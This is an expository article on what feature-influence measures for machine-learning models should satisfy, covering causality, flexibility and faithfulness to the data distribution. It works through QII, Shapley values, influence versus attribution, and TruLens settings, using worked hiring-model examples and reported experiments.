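# Causality, flexibility and faithfulness to the data distribution: what a measure of feature influence should satisfy

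## What is a feature-influence measure, and which three properties should it have?

A feature-influence measure is a rule that gives each input of a machine-learning model a number for how much that input affects the model's output. Such numbers are useful when a model makes important decisions and is too complicated for anyone to work out each input's effect from the code. For example, a moving company might use a model to score job applicants and hire the high scorers. The model receives each applicant's age, gender, weight-lifting ability, marital status and education. Women get lower scores on average, and we want to know how much gender affected the scores.

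The example comes from Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. Gender and lifting ability are correlated in the applicant pool, and both are correlated with getting hired. The company may have a defence of business necessity under US discrimination law if the model uses lifting ability, but not if it uses gender. A rejected applicant could also use influence numbers to find a wrong entry in the file, or to learn what to improve before applying again.

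### The model and its data

A model, for these purposes, is a function $f$ that takes a record $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a number. A feature is one entry of the record. To have something to compute with, suppose the moving company's model is

$$f(x) = 2 \times (\text{kilograms lifted}) + 10 \times (\text{years of education})$$

and ignores everything else. An applicant who lifts 50 kg and has 12 years of education scores 220.

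The data distribution $P$ gives the frequency of each record among the people who apply. Its support is the set of records that can occur. A 17-year-old with a doctorate fits the fields of the application form but, for practical purposes, lies outside the support, or "off the data". The model returns a score for any record, including this one, but nobody trained it on such people or checked how it scores them.

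The partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. For lifting, it is 2 points per kilogram. The derivative only describes the function near the current input, so it can miss the effect of larger changes. If the company gave no credit for lifting beyond 50 kg, the derivative for an applicant who lifts 80 kg would be zero, even though dropping to 20 kg would lower that applicant's score by 60 points. Derivatives also apply only to features that can change in small steps, which excludes a gender field with two possible entries.

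There are two ways to ask what happens to the score "when gender changes", and much of the subject depends on the difference between them. An intervention sets a feature to a new value and leaves the other features unchanged, as when someone edits the gender field in a woman's record and runs the model again. Conditioning selects the cases where the feature already has a given value, as when someone compares the men's records with the women's. Suppose the men lift 60 kg on average, the women lift 40 kg, and education is the same in both groups. Conditioning on gender then shows a gap of 40 points, while intervening on gender shows no gap, because the model doesn't use that field. Both results are correct, because conditioning describes the applicants together with the model and intervening describes the model alone.

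An influence measure must also specify which output it describes and for which inputs. The quantity of interest is the aspect of the model's behaviour under study, such as one applicant's score or the difference in hiring rates between women and men. The distribution of interest is the set of inputs to average over, with their weights, and may cover a single applicant, all the women or everybody. Features can also be units inside a neural network, which computes its output in layers. A slice cuts the network into two parts, and the units at the cut can be treated as features of the second part.

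*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes influence, the sensitivity of the output to a feature, from attribution, the amount of the output that one can credit to a feature. For an applicant who lifts 30 kg, the influence of lifting in this sense is 2 points per kilogram, while its attribution, measured against a reference applicant who lifts nothing, is 60 points. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, and a broad definition of influence measures has to cover both. But methods of the two kinds can be expected to give different numbers, even when neither is wrong.

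### The Shapley value

Measuring influence by changing one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. Datta and colleagues described a classifier that gives a positive result only to people who are both old and on a high income. For a young person with a low income, changing either age or income alone leaves the result negative, so a one-at-a-time measure gives both features zero influence, even though changing both flips the result. This is common in practice. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on the "adult" dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Of the 19,537 individuals they examined, more than half had no single feature with any influence on their own classification.

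The usual remedy comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide money among players who earned it together. Let $v$ be a function that assigns a number to every subset of the features: $v(\text{none})$ for the empty set, $v(1)$ for feature 1 alone, $v(1,2)$ for both, and so on. With two features, the Shapley value of feature 1 is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(1) - v(\text{none})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(1,2) - v(2)].$$

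The first bracket is what feature 1 adds when it comes first, and the second is what it adds when feature 2 is already there. The Shapley value averages the two. In the age-and-income case, let $v$ be the classifier's output (1 for yes, 0 for no) after someone has changed the features in the subset to "old" or "high". Only $v(1,2)$ equals 1, so each feature gets one half. For a less symmetrical case, take $v(\text{none}) = 0$, $v(1) = 6$, $v(2) = 2$ and $v(1,2) = 10$. Feature 1 gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(8) = 7$ and feature 2 gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(4) = 3$. Together the features add 2 more than the sum of their separate contributions, 6 and 2, and the formula splits that extra 2 evenly.

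With $n$ features, the players enter a room in random order, and each receives what it adds to the group already inside, averaged over all the orders. Written out over subsets $S$ that do not contain feature $i$, this is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{1}{n} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so exact computation soon becomes infeasible, and people instead estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

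Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the value, proved that it is the only rule with four properties. Features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score (symmetry). A feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero (dummy). The scores add up to $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$ (efficiency, usually called completeness in the literature on explaining models). The scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game (additivity). Datta and colleagues found additivity hard to motivate for influence, partly because it would make the scores double whenever the quantity of interest doubles. They preferred a characterisation by the game theorist Peyton Young, which keeps symmetry and efficiency but replaces the other two properties with the more natural requirement that a feature's score not fall when its contribution to every subset rises or stays the same. Young's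 properties lead to the same formula, however, so the scores still double when the quantity of interest does.

The Shapley value can be computed for any $v$, so it leaves open which $v$ to use. The hiring model needs a full record, so to compute $v(1)$ someone has to decide what values to give the absent features. These values can be drawn without regard to the present features, which gives the interventional Shapley value, or from applicants who resemble this one in the present features, which gives the conditional Shapley value. Because the dummy property is defined in terms of $v$, this choice also affects whether a feature that the model ignores counts as a dummy.

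### Causality, flexibility, faithfulness to the data

Causality requires the measure to track what causes the model's output, so a feature the model doesn't use should not score high merely because it is correlated with features the model does use. The correlation coefficient between gender and hiring violates this requirement in the moving company example, because it is large even though the model never reads the gender field.

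Flexibility requires that one measure answer many kinds of question. A rejected applicant asks about one score, a regulator asks about the gap between two groups, and an engineer may ask about a unit in the middle of the network. A measure that only computes the derivative of one prediction with respect to one record's inputs may be sound, but it cannot answer the regulator's question, which is about a difference in rates across thousands of people.

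Faithfulness to the data distribution, or distributional faithfulness, requires that influence depend only on how the model behaves on the distribution of interest. Suppose an analyst measures the influence of age by changing it to 17 in the record of an applicant with a doctorate, and the score drops sharply. The measure then reports a large influence based on a record that no real applicant would have. A second model could treat every real applicant exactly as the first does but score the 17-year-old with a doctorate differently, and the measure would then give age a different influence. Leino and colleagues justified the requirement by noting that a deep network behaves unpredictably away from its data, so an influence measured there may reflect accidents of training.

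The word "faithfulness" is easy to misread here, because most of the literature uses it for something else. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions of explanation properties and found no settled vocabulary; what one paper calls robustness, another calls stability or even fidelity. It uses faithfulness (or fidelity) to mean that an explanation captures the model's true decision process. *Machine Learning Explainability and Robustness*, a 2021 KDD tutorial whose presenters included Datta, Sen and Leino, uses the word in the same sense. It argues that faithfulness to the model lets us tell a bad explanation method from a bad model. If the method is faithful and the explanation still looks absurd, the model is probably at fault.

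The analyst's report about the teenage doctor is faithful to the model, because it truthfully describes what the model does with that record, but it is not faithful to the data. Calling a method "faithful" is therefore ambiguous unless one says what it is faithful to.

### Where the three properties come from

The list of causality, flexibility and distributional faithfulness summarises two papers from overlapping groups at Carnegie Mellon University. The 2016 paper, by Datta, Sen and Zick, is about Quantitative Input Influence, a family of measures that compare the model's behaviour before and after a feature is randomly replaced. Its three aims differ from that list. They were to answer a general class of queries, about individuals as well as groups, to account properly for correlated inputs, and to capture joint influence, as in the age-and-income case.

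Flexibility here means supporting the general class of queries described in "Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence". The causality requirement comes from that paper's treatment of correlated inputs, which was meant to determine whether a model uses gender or lifting ability when the two are correlated. Joint influence is not a separate property on the later list, but it is still important in this literature and is the reason Shapley values appear so often.

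Datta and Sen introduced the requirement of distributional faithfulness in 2018, in work with Leino, Matt Fredrikson and Linyi Li on explaining image classifiers. Their measure averages partial derivatives over the distribution of interest. They derived it from axioms, as earlier researchers had done with their own measures, but named distributional faithfulness as an important difference from that earlier work. They suspected that Integrated Gradients, a well-known alternative, does not meet this requirement, because its axioms don't enforce it.

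TruEra (2021), a company that Datta and Sen co-founded, then brought these ideas into software with TruLens, an open-source library for explaining neural networks. Flexibility is the property most visible in the library. Users choose a quantity of interest, the cuts that define a slice, and a distribution of interest. TruLens' *Attribution Parameterization* puts the choice of distribution under the heading "Explanation flexibility". TruEra also states the principle that a good explanation must capture what the model actually does, which is faithfulness in the ordinary sense.

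The 2016 method deals with correlated inputs by deliberately breaking the correlations, drawing a new value for one feature without regard to the rest of the record. If that feature is age in a pool of applicants, the method will eventually produce a 17-year-old with a doctorate. Under the 2018 requirement, a measure should not rely on such records.

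## What makes an influence measure causal?

A causal influence measure must be based on interventions, because correlation with the output does not show which features the model uses. Suppose a moving company's hiring model approves 20% of the women who apply. When an analyst replaces the gender entry in every woman's record with a random one, the approval rate does not change. Doing the same with weight-lifting ability raises women's approval rate by 20%. Both features are correlated with being hired, but only lifting ability was lowering women's approval rate.

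### Replacing one feature

Quantitative Input Influence (QII), which Datta and colleagues built on this test, works as follows. Draw a record $X$ from the data distribution, then draw a second record $U$ from the same distribution, independently of the first. Copy feature $i$ from $U$ into $X$, leave the other entries as they were, and call the result $X_{-i}U_i$. The influence of feature $i$ is the difference this makes to the quantity of interest $Q$, which may concern one person or a whole group:

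$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i).$$

Let $Q$ be the women's average score under the earlier scoring model, which gives 2 points per kilogram lifted and 10 per year of education. If the women lift 40 kg on average and have 12 years of education, $Q(X)$ is 200. Half the applicants are men, who lift 60 kg on average, so the whole pool averages 50 kg. Replacing the women's lifting entries with entries drawn from the pool raises their average score to 220, so lifting has an influence of $200 - 220 = -20$. The influence is negative because the women score lower with their own lifting entries than with entries from the pool.

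Gender has exactly zero influence here, as does any feature that a model ignores. If $f$ does not use feature $i$, then $f(X_{-i}U_i) = f(X)$ for every draw, so $Q$ cannot change. This holds because the other features keep their values. Conditioning on gender lets those values change, which is why it gave a 40-point gap.

A model can still use a feature whose measured influence is zero. For example, a model might hire people who have exactly one of two qualifications, where half the applicants hold each qualification, independently of the other. Redrawing one qualification turns some hires into rejections and just as many rejections into hires. The hiring rate stays at 50%, so the influence on that rate is zero. Datta and colleagues also defined a measure that avoids this cancelling by averaging over individuals the probability that redrawing the feature changes a person's classification,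 which is one half in this example.

In practice nobody knows the data distribution, so the analyst draws both records from a dataset. By the bound that Datta and colleagues used, 37,000 samples are enough to keep the probability of an error larger than 0.01 under 5%, whatever the size of the dataset. Leo Breiman's permutation importance (2001) had already used the replacement step. It shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much accuracy the model loses. QII uses the same operation to measure effects on quantities other than accuracy, and also applies it to sets of features.

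### Joint and marginal influence

A measure of influence must cover sets of features because two features can each make the other redundant. Suppose the company hires anyone who lifts at least 50 kg or holds a forklift licence. Of every ten applicants, three have both qualifications, one has only the strength, one has only the licence, and five have neither. Consider an applicant with both, and let $Q$ be the probability that the model hires this person. Redrawing either entry alone leaves $Q$ unchanged because the other qualification is enough, so each feature alone has zero influence.

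To measure the joint influence of a set $S$, one replaces all its features at once with values from a single random record:

$$\iota(S) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-S}U_S).$$

For the pair, the new values come from an applicant with neither qualification half the time, so the joint influence is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Taking both values from the same record keeps the correlation between them but breaks their correlation with everything outside the set. Four in ten applicants have each qualification, so drawing the values separately would leave this applicant with neither in only 36% of cases, and the joint influence would be 0.36.

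The marginal influence of a feature $i$ given a set $S$ is the influence it adds once the features in $S$ have been replaced, $\iota(S \cup \{i\}) - \iota(S)$. The licence adds 0 when it is replaced first and 0.5 when lifting has already been replaced. Averaging these marginal influences over the possible orders gives the interventional Shapley value, which is 0.25 for both the licence and lifting. The game here counts the features that have been replaced, whereas the usual description counts those still present, but both give the same scores.

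### Experiments on income and arrests

Datta and colleagues tested the measures on two datasets. One was the "adult" income data, about 31,000 records from the US census. The other came from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which followed people born between 1980 and 1984. As a stand-in for predictive policing, they trained classifiers on the survey's answers about age, gender, race, region, drug use and smoking to predict whether a person had ever been arrested.

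They trained four types of classifier on each dataset, once with gender as an input and once without. They then compared the average QII of gender, meaning the probability that redrawing its value changes a classification, with several measures of association between gender and the output. The table gives QII next to the ordinary correlation coefficient.

| Classifier and data | Correlation, trained with gender | Correlation, trained without | QII, trained with gender | QII, trained without |
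|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, income | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, arrests | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Support vector machine, income | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Support vector machine, arrests | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Decision tree, income | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Decision tree, arrests | 0.262 | 0.257 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Forest of trees, income | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.012 | 0 |
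| Forest of trees, arrests | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.109 | 0 |

The definition guarantees the zeros, so only the correlation columns are informative. These columns hardly differ, and in two rows the correlation is higher for the classifier that never received gender. A reader could not tell from the correlations alone which classifiers used gender.

In a second experiment, Datta and colleagues assigned ZIP codes to people at random, declared a fraction of the codes discriminatory, and gave a negative result to everyone in the protected group who lived in them. As the fraction grew, the measured influence of gender on the income classifier rose almost linearly, while the influence of marital status, which had been the largest, fell. This is better evidence that QII tracks the size of an effect, because the experimenters knew how much discrimination they had added.

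Datta and colleagues also measured influence on the gap between groups. In the income data, randomising marital status reduced the gap between men's and women's rates of positive classification by 0.09, while randomising sex itself reduced it by 0.07. In the arrest data, randomising drug history increased the gap between racial groups by 0.08, so the classifier's use of drug history was making its results more equal by race. They concluded from the income result that a classifier without inputs like marital status would be fairer. That conclusion is somewhat hasty, because randomising an input tests an existing classifier, and a newly trained one could pick up the same information from other inputs. Their own comparison suggests this could happen, since training without gender left the correlation with gender nearly unchanged.

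The reports for individuals used Shapley values. One 23-year-old man in the income data had capital gains of about $14,000, but the classifier put him in the low-income class, even though only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 belong to it. He might have suspected his ethnicity or country of origin, but the largest influences were marital status, relationship and education. In the arrest data, a classifier predicted an arrest for a Black man with no history of drug use or smoking, mainly because of his race, birth year and gender. Computing such a report took about 7 seconds for logistic regression and 42 minutes for the support vector machine, which is much slower to run.

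### The model's output and the world

All these numbers describe a computer program. Marital status had the largest average influence on the income classifier, but this does not mean that getting married raises anyone's pay.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, made the distinction precise by using two variables for each feature, one for the real attribute of the person and one for the entry that goes into the algorithm. Normally the entry is a copy of the attribute. An intervention overwrites the entry and leaves the person alone. Since the entries fully determine the output, an analyst can work out the effect of overwriting some of them without knowing how the attributes affect one another in the world. Let $T$ be the set of entries to fix, $\bar T$ the remaining ones and $Y$ the model's output. In the notation of the computer scientist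 Judea Pearl, where "do" marks an intervention,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})].$$

On the right, the remaining entries come from their usual joint distribution, regardless of the values in $T$. Janzing and colleagues wrote that Datta and colleagues already had these ideas, at least implicitly. Janzing's group restated them because other researchers were using conditional Shapley values, which can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores.

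Editing an entry can affect the score differently from changing the person. An applicant who spends a year in school gains 10 points through the education entry, but if she stops training and lifts 5 kg less, she loses those 10 points. The scoring model may also be wrong about whether the year makes her better at moving furniture.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguished different ways a feature can be irrelevant. It is functionally irrelevant if the prediction function does not depend on it anywhere, statistically irrelevant if it is independent of the outcome, and causally irrelevant if intervening on it leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. Gender at the moving company is functionally irrelevant but statistically relevant to the score. Raskutti and colleagues argued against benchmarking two methods against each other unless both target the same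 kind of irrelevance. By that standard, the table above should not be read as a benchmark of QII against correlation, because its two columns measure different things. It does show that correlation is the wrong tool for detecting whether a classifier uses gender.

The two kinds of cause are still often confused. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that split a prediction into one score per feature, lists claims from published applied papers that no standard method supports without strong assumptions about how the data arose. One is that a feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". That criticism seems right, since claims about the world need a separate causal model. But the taxonomy goes too far when it also lists the claim that a feature caused a prediction. An analyst who has intervened on the model's inputs and watched the prediction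 change can make that claim without any assumption about how the data arose.

Other methods measure a feature's influence on the process that generated the data, and they tend to rank features differently from methods that explain a model's predictions. *FADO* (2026) trains a network on many synthetic datasets to estimate, for a new table of data, the effect of intervening on each feature in the process that generated the table. The reliability of its scores presumably depends on how closely real data resemble the synthetic data. *CAS* (2026) starts from an intervention effect that researchers have already identified and divides it among features. In data on 5,099 people from a Pennsylvania experiment with bonuses for unemployed workers, it ranked the features differently from SHAP, a popular software package that applies Shapley values to predictions.

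### Influence from labelled data alone

Computing QII requires running the model on edited records, but an outsider often has only a list of past cases and their decisions. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2019) uses six axioms to derive a family of formulas that can be computed from such a list. The most distinctive axiom is monotonicity. For example, the claim that old age caused a loan rejection should become stronger if we find older people who were also rejected, and weaker if we find older people who got their loans. Another axiom requires expected influence to be zero when the labels are random. The other four concern shifting the data, rotating or reflecting it, changing it slightly, and swapping the two labels.

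The measures that satisfy all six, called monotone influence measures, have the form

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} (y - x)\,\alpha(\lVert y - x\rVert)\,s(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the case to explain, $y$ runs over the other cases, and $s(x,y)$ is $+1$ if the two have the same label and $-1$ if they do not. The weight $\alpha$ can be any non-negative function of the distance between them. Each case with the same label pulls the influence vector towards itself, and each case with the other label pushes it away.

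Suppose a company hires anyone who lifts at least 50 kg, and women are coded as 0 and men as 1. We want to explain the result for a man who lifts 60 kg and was hired, and the only other record is a woman who lifts 40 kg and was not. Then $y - x$ is $(-1, -20)$, and the sign flips because the labels differ. Lifting therefore gets an influence of $20\alpha$, and gender gets a positive influence of $\alpha$ even though the hiring rule does not use gender.

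The same thing happened on real data. The Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List scores people with criminal records from 0 to 500 for their risk of involvement in a shooting. The algorithm uses eight attributes, which do not include race or sex. Sliwinski and colleagues adapted the formula to numerical scores and used the 398,684 published records to measure the influence of those eight attributes and six others. For one person with a score of 346, race had an influence of 38.55, larger in magnitude than that of every attribute the algorithm used except age (−66.35). The year of last contact with the police, which the algorithm also does not use directly, had an influence of 45.32.

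Sliwinski and colleagues attributed this to the correlation between race and the attributes the algorithm used, and said that one needs access to the algorithm to establish that race is not an input. No measure computed from the labels alone can avoid this problem. Suppose every man in the applicant pool can lift at least 50 kg and no woman can. A rule that hires men and a rule that hires people who can lift 50 kg then produce identical labels, so any such measure must give the same values for both rules.

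A monotone influence measure can still support a claim about the pattern of decisions, for example that people resembling this applicant, but older, tended to get the same result. An outsider may not be able to learn more than that when the operator keeps the algorithm secret. The measure also requires enough similar cases. On 12,156 small photographs of happy and sad faces, it gave sensible results for a typical smiling face, highlighting a bright mouth with dark corners. It gave no meaningful result for a tilted face, probably because few others in the data were tilted. The measure also scores features one at a time, so it misses joint effects like the one in the forklift example.

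### Records that nobody has

An analyst with access to the model can tell the two hiring rules apart by taking a woman's record, changing the lifting entry to 60 kg and running the model. But no woman in that pool lifts 60 kg. Sliwinski and colleagues considered it a major drawback of QII that it has to query the classifier on points outside the dataset, some of which may be nonsensical. With medical records of men and women, for example, the classifier might have to handle "pregnant men".

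The income experiment had the same problem. The adult data record both marital status and relationship, a field with values such as "husband" and "own child". Redrawing marital status but not relationship produces records of husbands who have never married, and redrawing sex produces records of female husbands. Marital status and relationship were among the most influential features in that experiment. Some of their influence, and some of the influence of gender in the table, must come from how the classifiers happened to treat such records, but Datta and colleagues did not report how much.

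## What does flexibility mean, and what does it cost?

A flexible influence measure lets the analyst choose the quantity of interest (what to explain), the distribution of interest (for which inputs) and the slice (at which level of the model). Leino and colleagues made all three into parameters of one measure. When analysts change any of these, they ask a different question and usually get different influence values.

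### Quantities of interest

Suppose the moving company hires anyone who can lift at least 50 kg. Half the applicants are women, and 20% of the women and 60% of the men can lift that much, so the company hires 40% of the pool. An analyst uses QII to measure the influence of lifting ability, replacing each applicant's lifting entry with a random one from the pool. Every applicant then has a 40% chance of being hired.

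| Question | Quantity of interest | Before | After | Influence of lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the company hire this woman, who lifts 55 kg? | Her probability of being hired | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Why does it hire so few women? | Women's approval rate | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Why do men do better than women? | Men's approval rate minus women's | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| What determines how many people it hires? | Approval rate of the whole pool | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

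All four influences correctly describe the same feature of the same model. The last one is zero because the replacement helps women exactly as much as it hurts men.

One could also measure the gap between groups as a ratio. Under the "80% rule" in US employment law, the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for everyone else, and here the ratio is a third. Datta and colleagues used the difference because the ratio is unstable when a model approves few people. If a company hires 2 of 100 men and 1 of 100 women, the ratio is one half. Hiring one more woman raises it to 1, while the difference only moves from 0.01 to 0.

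For a model that sorts inputs into many classes, we can also use the comparative quantity $f_i - f_j$, where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the outputs for classes $i$ and $j$, to ask why the model assigned one class rather than another. Suppose one unit in an image classifier responds to wheels and another to hard roofs. A small increase in the wheel unit raises the scores for "sports car" and "convertible" at a rate of 5 each. The same increase in the roof unit raises "sports car" at a rate of 2 and lowers "convertible" at a rate of 3. If the quantity is the "sports car" score, the wheel unit has more influence, 5 against 2. If it is "sports car" minus "convertible", the wheel unit gets $5 - 5 = 0$ and the roof unit gets $2 - (-3) = 5$.

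Leino and colleagues found this pattern in VGG16, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. For a photograph of a sports car, the two units with the most influence on the "sports car" output responded to the wheel and the side of the car. With the comparative quantity, the most influential unit responded to the hard top. They judged what each unit responded to by looking at the highlighted regions of a few pictures, so the result is more an illustration than a test, but it agrees with the obvious difference between the two kinds of car.

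### "Is" or "are"

Comparative quantities also suit language models, because grammar supplies pairs of words where only one is correct. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can fill in blanks in sentences. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave it sentences of the form "the farmer that the parents love ___ tall". Their quantity of interest was the score for the correct verb minus the score for the wrong one, here "is" minus "are". The score for "is" alone would also reflect whatever makes any verb likely in that position.

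They then traced the influence of each word through the network by picking the most influential node at each layer. BERT's layers contain attention heads, which move information between words, and skip connections, which copy a word's representation to the next layer. Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes on the resulting routes. Other researchers had been using attention weights to show how information flows through such models, and this result suggested that those weights left out most of the route.

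The subject pushed BERT towards the correct verb, and the noun between subject and verb ("parents") pushed it towards the wrong one. Other words had effects that grammar doesn't justify. When the subject was singular, BERT seemed to treat "that" as a singular pronoun, which helped it choose "is" for the wrong reason. "Love" and "hate" also acted somewhat like singular nouns, and "like" less so. In sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in between, BERT was right 100% of the time with "love", 99% with "hate" and 82% with "like". Lu and colleagues acknowledged that these readings of individual sentences needed more quantitative support. The readings are also based on two BERT models of that period, so they are little evidence about later language models.

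### Distributions and slices

The distribution of interest determines whom or what an explanation is about. If the moving company's scoring model gives no credit for lifting beyond 50 kg, the derivative for a single applicant is 2 below that limit and 0 above it. The average derivative is 1.6 over the women, 80% of whom are below the limit, 0.8 over the men, and 1.2 over all applicants. Similarly, an analyst of an image classifier can ask why it labelled one photograph "cat", what it generally relies on to recognise cats, or which units matter across all its classes.

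The choice of slice sets the level of the explanation. If $h$ computes the units at the slice and $g$ computes the output from them, then $f(x) = g(h(x))$, and each entry of $h(x)$ gets a score. TruLens' *Slices* explains that, in a face recogniser, a slice in a low layer may pick out edges, and one in a higher layer may pick out a nose or mouth.

These two choices depend on each other. Leino and colleagues switched off features of VGG16 in order of influence and recorded how fast the output for the predicted class fell. For units in a late layer, a single ranking averaged over the whole class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each photograph. For pixels, the averaged ranking did clearly worse. A pelican can be anywhere in a picture, so no pixel has the same role in every pelican photograph, but a unit that detects beaks might. An average over a class is therefore much more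 useful with a slice inside the network. The comparison is imperfect because they ranked the pixels with a different method, Integrated Gradients, which averages derivatives along a line from a baseline.

Leino and colleagues also compared their method, which they called influence-directed explanations, with six others by the choices each one offers:

| Method | Choice of quantity | Choice of distribution | Scores for internal units |
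|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-directed explanations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | No | Limited | No |
| Simple Taylor decomposition | No | Limited | No |
| Sensitivity analysis | No | No | No |
| Deconvolution | No | No | Only as a step |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | Only as a step |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | No | Limited | Only as a step |

"Limited" means the user can choose a baseline but not a whole distribution. "Only as a step" means the method computes scores for internal units to calculate scores for pixels, but doesn't use the internal scores to explain anything.

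The column for quantities understates the flexibility of the competing methods, because it describes how people had presented them more than what they can do. Sensitivity analysis takes the derivative of an output at one input, but an analyst could take the derivative of $f_i - f_j$ instead. The same is true of Integrated Gradients.

### The choices as parameters

The TruLens library lets users choose the quantity to explain. In its general method, described in TruLens' *Attribution Methods*, they can enter one class number to explain that class, two for the comparative quantity, or "max" for the class with the highest score. TruLens' *Quantities of Interest* also includes the activation of an internal unit and any differentiable function of the output that the user writes.

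Integrated Gradients is one combination of these settings. It assigns scores to the input, takes the quantity from the output, and uses a set of points (50 by default) on the line from the baseline to the input as the distribution. The user can still replace the quantity, so the library's version of Integrated Gradients can explain "sports car" rather than "convertible".

In practice there are more than three settings. One allows the baseline to be at a different layer from the points the method averages over. With text, for example, there is nothing halfway between the word "Hello" and a blank, so TruLens lets users define the baseline as a word and do the averaging on the vectors that represent words inside the model. Another setting multiplies each derivative by the feature's activation, which converts an influence into an attribution.

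### Influence, attribution and completeness

An attribution is a share of the output that depends on a baseline, whereas influence, in the narrow sense of sensitivity, does not have to depend on one. For the applicant who lifts 30 kg, lifting gets 60 points against a baseline of 0 kg and −20 points against a baseline of 40 kg, but its influence is 2 points per kilogram in both cases.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan argued in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) that influence gives wrong answers for units inside a network. They proposed conductance, which measures how much of the Integrated Gradients attribution to the inputs passes through each internal unit. Conductance satisfies completeness, so the scores of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

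Dhamdhere and colleagues' main example is a network with one internal unit. The unit computes $y = -x$, and the network outputs $y$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The unit's influence is +1, because the output rises by 1 when $y$ rises by 1. Its conductance is −1, which matches the change in the output. They considered the influence's positive sign highly undesirable, since this is the only unit in its layer and must be responsible for the whole change.

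Leino and colleagues replied that this objection assumes completeness, which they saw no reason to demand of a measure of sensitivity. They added that completeness isn't universal even for attributions. Game theorists use several indices to measure voters' power, and the mathematician Philip Straffin had shown that one index with completeness and one without it are each appropriate, depending on how independent the voters are.

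The reply seems right about the example. Both numbers are true, and multiplying the influence, +1, by the change in the unit, −1, gives the conductance. A sensitivity can't satisfy completeness in general. For the function $f(x) = 2x$, the sensitivity must be 2 at every input, while completeness with a baseline of 0 requires a score of $2x$, and the two agree only at $x = 1$. A later version, *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2019), made completeness an explicit axiom. It proved that, for functions on bounded discrete domains, completeness and two other axioms allow only averages of methods that add up derivatives along a path. The theorem assumes completeness, so someone who doubts that axiom can still reject the conclusion.

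The experiments favour conductance more clearly. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters (groups of units that look for the same pattern everywhere in an image) from a network, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The resulting drop in the class score correlated at 0.79 with conductance and 0.487 with influence. In another test, they trained small classifiers on the five filters ranked highest by each measure. Averaged over four tasks, accuracy was 69% with the filters chosen by conductance and 49% with those chosen by influence. Lu and colleagues later set all but a few selected nodes in BERT to zero. On the "is" or "are" sentences above, accuracy was 93% with nodes chosen by conductance and 66% with nodes chosen by influence, where guessing would give 50%. Datta, who helped devise the influence measure, co-authored that study.

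However, removal tests favor attribution because removing a unit takes away its whole activation. Removing a unit whose activation is near zero will change the output little, even if the output is very sensitive to that unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues also computed influence along the line from a baseline, which is only one possible distribution of interest, so their results don't show how influence averaged over real photographs would have done. The evidence supports using attribution to find the units that a particular output depends on, but sensitivity is still the right quantity for predicting what a small change to a unit would do.

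### What the choices cost

Every free choice can change the answer, so people can choose whatever gives them a convenient answer. A moving company accused of discrimination could truthfully report that lifting ability has zero influence on its hiring rate, and leave out that lifting ability has an influence of 0.4 on the gap between men and women.

A feature's influence depends just as much on the comparison case. Datta and colleagues let the analyst replace a feature with a fixed value instead of a random one, for example to explain one person's result compared with another's. For the woman who lifts 55 kg and was hired, the influence of lifting is 0.6 when she is compared with the pool. It is zero when she is compared with a man who lifts 60 kg, because she would still be hired if her lifting entry were 60 kg.

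An analyst can easily choose between explaining raw scores and explaining probabilities without noticing, because image classifiers usually turn raw scores into probabilities at the last step. If "sports car" and "convertible" are the only classes, the probability $p$ of "sports car" depends only on the difference between their raw scores, and its derivative is $p(1-p)$ times the derivative of that difference. When $p$ is 0.9, the wheel unit from the earlier example has an influence of zero on the probability, and the roof unit has an influence of $0.09 \times 5 = 0.45$. An analyst explaining "the output for sports car" would therefore name the wheel if the output is a raw score and the roof if it is a probability. Leino and colleagues used probabilities in their car example, while Dhamdhere and colleagues used raw scores.

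Software defaults make such choices for the user. The general method in TruLens is called "InternalInfluence", but it returns attributions by default because it multiplies by the activation unless the user turns that setting off. Two people using different settings could get correct scores with opposite signs for the same model and photograph.

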